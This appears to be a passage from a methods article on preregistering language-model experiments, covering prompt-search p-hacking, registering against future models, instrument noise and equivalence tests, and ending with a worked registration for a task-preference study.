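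Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that language models make such searches unusually tempting because testing another version takes seconds and costs pennies, while a human study would require recruiting and paying more participants. To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull an estimate toward it. The experiment combined nine models with different system prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions. Some showed a reversed effect, some none, and others an effect stronger than the usual human range, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing among them.

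Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show the versions the researcher abandoned. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register the exact wording of every prompt and to disclose how many they tried beforehand. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know, since the researcher may have chosen that one because it gave the expected result.

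Registration can't correct a biased text. If the experimenter registers one of the 20 texts at random, the expected shift is zero, but the chosen text will typically shift the choice by about 2.4 points in either direction. Registering five texts and averaging over them reduces this to about 1.1 points, but doesn't remove any bias that all the texts share. Registration also can't stop an experimenter from testing texts in private and then registering the one that gives the result they want. Drawing at random from texts that have never been given to any model prevents this selection, though readers still have to trust the experimenter's account of the draw.

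### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make a private search less useful. The researcher develops a prompt on existing models, then registers it with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the real test on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so the prompt can't have been tuned against that model before registration.

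The researchers tested this protocol on two tasks in which they knew the right answer. In one, models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-generated. The researchers presumed people had written all of them, so they counted a configuration (a prompt and its settings) as manipulating the result if the model labeled at least 3% "AI". In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so they counted a configuration as manipulating the result if the model chose that day at least 53% of the time.

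Researchers tested 11 configurations on 20 models. Some used a plain question, while others included a hint at the desired answer or changed the sampling settings. A configuration that crossed the threshold on one model failed to cross it on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%).

Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment. Grok 4.20 was the first eligible model released afterwards, and six of the seven configurations that had crossed a threshold on GPT-5.4 did not cross one on Grok. GPT-5.4 came out shortly before the registration and wasn't on its list of pilot models, so the registration didn't cover the GPT-5.4 side of this comparison.

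The diary result probably overstates how much manipulation the protocol blocked. With 100 diary pairs, a configuration with a true rate of 50% would reach the 53% threshold by chance about 31% of the time. In the published data, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) crossed it. Configurations that had crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next 27% of the time, so a first success was little help in predicting the next result. Many of the blocked cases may have been chance results that would also have disappeared in a new sample from the same model. For the reviews, 12% of results crossed the threshold, but configurations that had crossed it on one model did so again on the next 26% of the time, which suggests that some had an effect that carried over between models.

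The protocol had little downside in this evaluation. The median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a real difference between the days, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the original model did.

The protocol suits claims about language models in general better than claims about one model's preferences. Suppose one model shows a preference for metaphors when given a registered text, but its successor doesn't. The first result might have been an artifact of the text, or the two models might have different preferences. Testing the next model is therefore a useful follow-up, but it can't replace a careful test of the first model.

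### Measuring the instrument before setting thresholds

A registered threshold is useful only if the instrument can meet it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes two registered studies that failed for this reason. In the first, a model estimated how likely each of four partial solutions to an arithmetic problem was to be correct. The solution rankings from a repeat measurement had to have a median correlation of at least 0.90 with the original rankings, but the median was 0.40.

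In the second study, a model ranked ten candidate solutions. The researchers repeated 100 identical requests at least a day later and required 99 to produce the same ranking, but only 78 did. The technical records showed nothing wrong in either study because every request had received a valid answer.

The first threshold failed because many of the solutions were practically tied. The median smallest gap between the four estimates was about 0.0000000003, while repeating an estimate typically changed it by 0.007. Taking more samples couldn't solve this. A simulated design with 748,000 calls did not reach the threshold in any of 500 attempts.

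In the second study, when the researchers repeated the requests several times a day, the median share of identical rankings was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. This counted against the overnight change they had first suspected. Services that host models can return different answers to identical requests, so the study could never have met a 99% threshold. The pilot that showed this cost about 3 yuan, but it came after the two studies had used almost 53,000 request attempts.

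Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring an instrument's noise in a pilot, simulating how often it would pass a proposed threshold, and only then fixing the threshold. A sound instrument should pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. In a preference experiment, this means repeating the bare prompt first. If two runs of the bare prompt typically differ by 3 points, neutral text that has no effect would often fail a rule requiring a difference of less than 2 points.

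The registration also has to specify the summary statistic. In the same 100 repeated rankings, the full order matched 78% of the time, the top choice 95% and the order of pairs of solutions 98.6%. If the researchers had chosen the statistic after seeing the results, they could have presented the failure as near-perfect stability. These figures come from rankings of arithmetic solutions, many of them nearly tied, so a preference experiment needs its own pilot.

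### Public registries and private records

Researchers use "preregistered" for records that offer quite different protection. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the term means the researchers wrote their predictions in timestamped files in the project's own repository and recorded a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The paper states that this is "not a third-party registry".

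A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was made, but not when that was. If the researchers control the repository, readers have to trust its dates. Readers also have to trust that the researchers didn't prepare several such files and mention only the one that succeeded. Private records still help honest researchers keep to their plans, but they are weaker evidence for everyone else.

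A public registry records a registration date that the researchers don't control. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) registered on the Open Science Framework (OSF) before generating its main test data. The registration included hashes of the lists assigning discussion groups to calibration or testing, so the researchers couldn't move a group after seeing the results.

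Researchers who don't want to reveal a plan early can register it under an embargo. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) did this and also recorded a hash and a fixed version in its repository. Someone could still register several plans under embargo and report only one, but Thomas and colleagues note that OSF eventually makes registrations public and that another registry, AsPredicted, flags and blocks near-duplicates.

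### Showing that a shift is small enough

Researchers need an equivalence test to call a text neutral, because a nonsignificant shift may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a real one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the procedure. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets the largest effect that would not matter, and afterwards checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction.

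Let μ<sub>n</sub> be the true rate of choosing metaphors under neutral text, μ<sub>0</sub> the rate under the bare prompt, and Δ the bound. The standard method tries to reject two hypotheses:

$$H_{01}: \mu_n - \mu_0 \le -\Delta, \qquad H_{02}: \mu_n - \mu_0 \ge +\Delta$$

Rejecting both one-sided null hypotheses at the 5% level means that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. Suppose the bound is 5 points. A text with an estimated shift of 1 point and an interval from −6 to 8 fails because the interval extends past the bound, even though the shift isn't significant. If the estimated shift is 2 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, the text passes, because its effect on the choice is significant but smaller than the experimenter decided would matter. Zheng and colleagues didn't set a 5-point bound beforehand, but by this standard their off-topic passages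 would have passed and their on-topic passages would have failed.

The equivalence bound needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a bound of 5 points to test whether the eight models in one group had equivalent scores, because that group's scores differed from another group's by 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for bounds of 3 and 7 points. A bound in percentage points is more lenient when the model strongly favors one option, because the same change in log-odds then moves the choice rate less.

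A bound calculated from the results can't demonstrate equivalence, because every interval fits inside some bound. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports, for each result, the smallest bound it would pass. It rightly describes these bounds as showing which effects the data exclude, not as demonstrating equivalence.

Equivalence tests also need large samples. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of items required:

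$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\,\text{sd}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For 80% power, the paper sets the two *z* values at 1.64 and 0.84. With a 5-point bound and choices near an even split, this gives 1,237 trials in each condition. But when the true shift is zero, the interval can extend past the bound at either end, so the second value should be 1.28. This raises the requirement to 1,713 trials in each condition, and 1,237 would give only 60% power. If the true shift isn't zero, even more trials are needed.

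### A complete registration for the two chores

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that a registration should cover prompt variations, model settings, the analysis and the limits of the claims. The one below does this for the choice between conversions and metaphors. Its pilot figures are invented. Each trial uses this prompt:

> [neutral text, or nothing]
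>
> Which of these two tasks would you rather do?
>
> (A) Convert twenty temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
>
> (B) Write four one-sentence metaphors for abstract nouns.
>
> Answer only with (A) or (B).

The neutral texts are:

1. Carpenters sand a table's edges smooth before they varnish it.
2. Most harbors have a wall that shelters boats from waves.
3. Beavers build dams from branches, mud and stones in streams.
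4. The station keeps its spare chairs in a room downstairs.
5. Oak, beech, ash, elm, birch, maple, willow, larch, pine, cedar.

The list of trees can show whether an effect depends on ordinary prose. The earlier sentence about bookbinders is left out because books are closely associated with writing, which might favor the metaphors.

| Item | Registered decision |
|---|---|
| Public record | Post this plan and the analysis code on OSF before the first registered trial. |
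| Earlier tests | The pilot ran the bare prompt 200 times. The model chose metaphors 142 times, conversions 55 times, and gave 3 invalid answers. These trials don't count toward the results. |
| Choice of texts | Draw four texts at random from 20 sentences and one from five word lists. No model has seen any of them in a test. |
| Length and placement | Each text has ten words and appears before the question in the same message, followed by a blank line. |
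| Model | Use the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt, a temperature of 1 and a limit of 50 tokens. Start a new conversation for each trial and record the model name returned with each answer. |
| Orders and labels | Use both orders of the chores and both assignments of the letters, with equal numbers of trials for the four combinations. |
| Sample size | Collect 8,000 answers with the bare prompt and 4,000 with each neutral text, 28,000 in total. Collect half on each of two days, in random order. |
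| Main measure | Calculate the share of valid answers that choose metaphors, averaged equally over the four combinations. Report each combination as well. |
| Refusals | Count any answer that doesn't name exactly one label as invalid, and don't retry it. If more than 5% are invalid in any condition, draw no conclusion about preference. Otherwise, repeat the analysis with invalid answers counted as choices of the less popular chore. Conclusions have to hold both ways. |
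| Equivalence bound | A neutral text passes if the 90% interval for its difference from the bare prompt lies within ±5 points. |
| Preference rule | Claim a preference only if the 95% interval for the choice of metaphors is entirely above 55%, or entirely below 45%, with the bare prompt and all five texts. |
| Stability check | Compare the bare prompt's results on the two days, using the same 5-point bound. |
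| Follow-up | Repeat the experiment on the first general-purpose GPT model released after registration, excluding mini and nano versions, and report it separately. |

The 5-point bound follows from the preference rule. The experimenter treats any rate between 45% and 55% as practically even, so a smaller shift can't turn an exactly even split into a claimed preference. With this sample size, a text that truly shifts the choice rate by 2 points has about a 93% chance of passing.

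The neutral conditions produce 20,000 answers but use only five texts. *A validity-guided workflow* advises basing sample sizes on independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of counting every answer. The results will therefore apply to these five texts, and a claim about neutral text in general would require many more. The plan also uses only one wording of the question, so a broader claim about the two chores would need a registered set of paraphrases.

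The last part of the registration states what the experimenter may conclude:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The bare prompt fails the stability check | The instrument may be too unstable, so the experiment supports no conclusion about the texts or the preference. |
| All five texts pass, and metaphors meet the preference rule | The model prefers metaphors in this forced choice, and none of the five texts shifts the choice by 5 points or more from the bare prompt. |
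| All five texts pass, and every 90% interval for the choice rate lies between 45% and 55% | The choice is close to even. If the model mostly gives the same letter or picks the same position, response bias may be hiding a preference. |
| A text's interval extends past the bound but also includes smaller shifts | The experiment hasn't shown whether that text is close enough to the bare prompt. The text stays in the results. |
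| A text's interval lies entirely outside the bound | The text and the bare prompt produce different choices. The experiment doesn't show which of them is closer to neutral. |
| Metaphors meet the preference rule, but a text fails the equivalence test | The model favors metaphors in all six contexts, but the strength of the preference may depend on the context. |
| Metaphors exceed 55% in some contexts but not others | The experimenter reports each context separately and claims no overall preference. |
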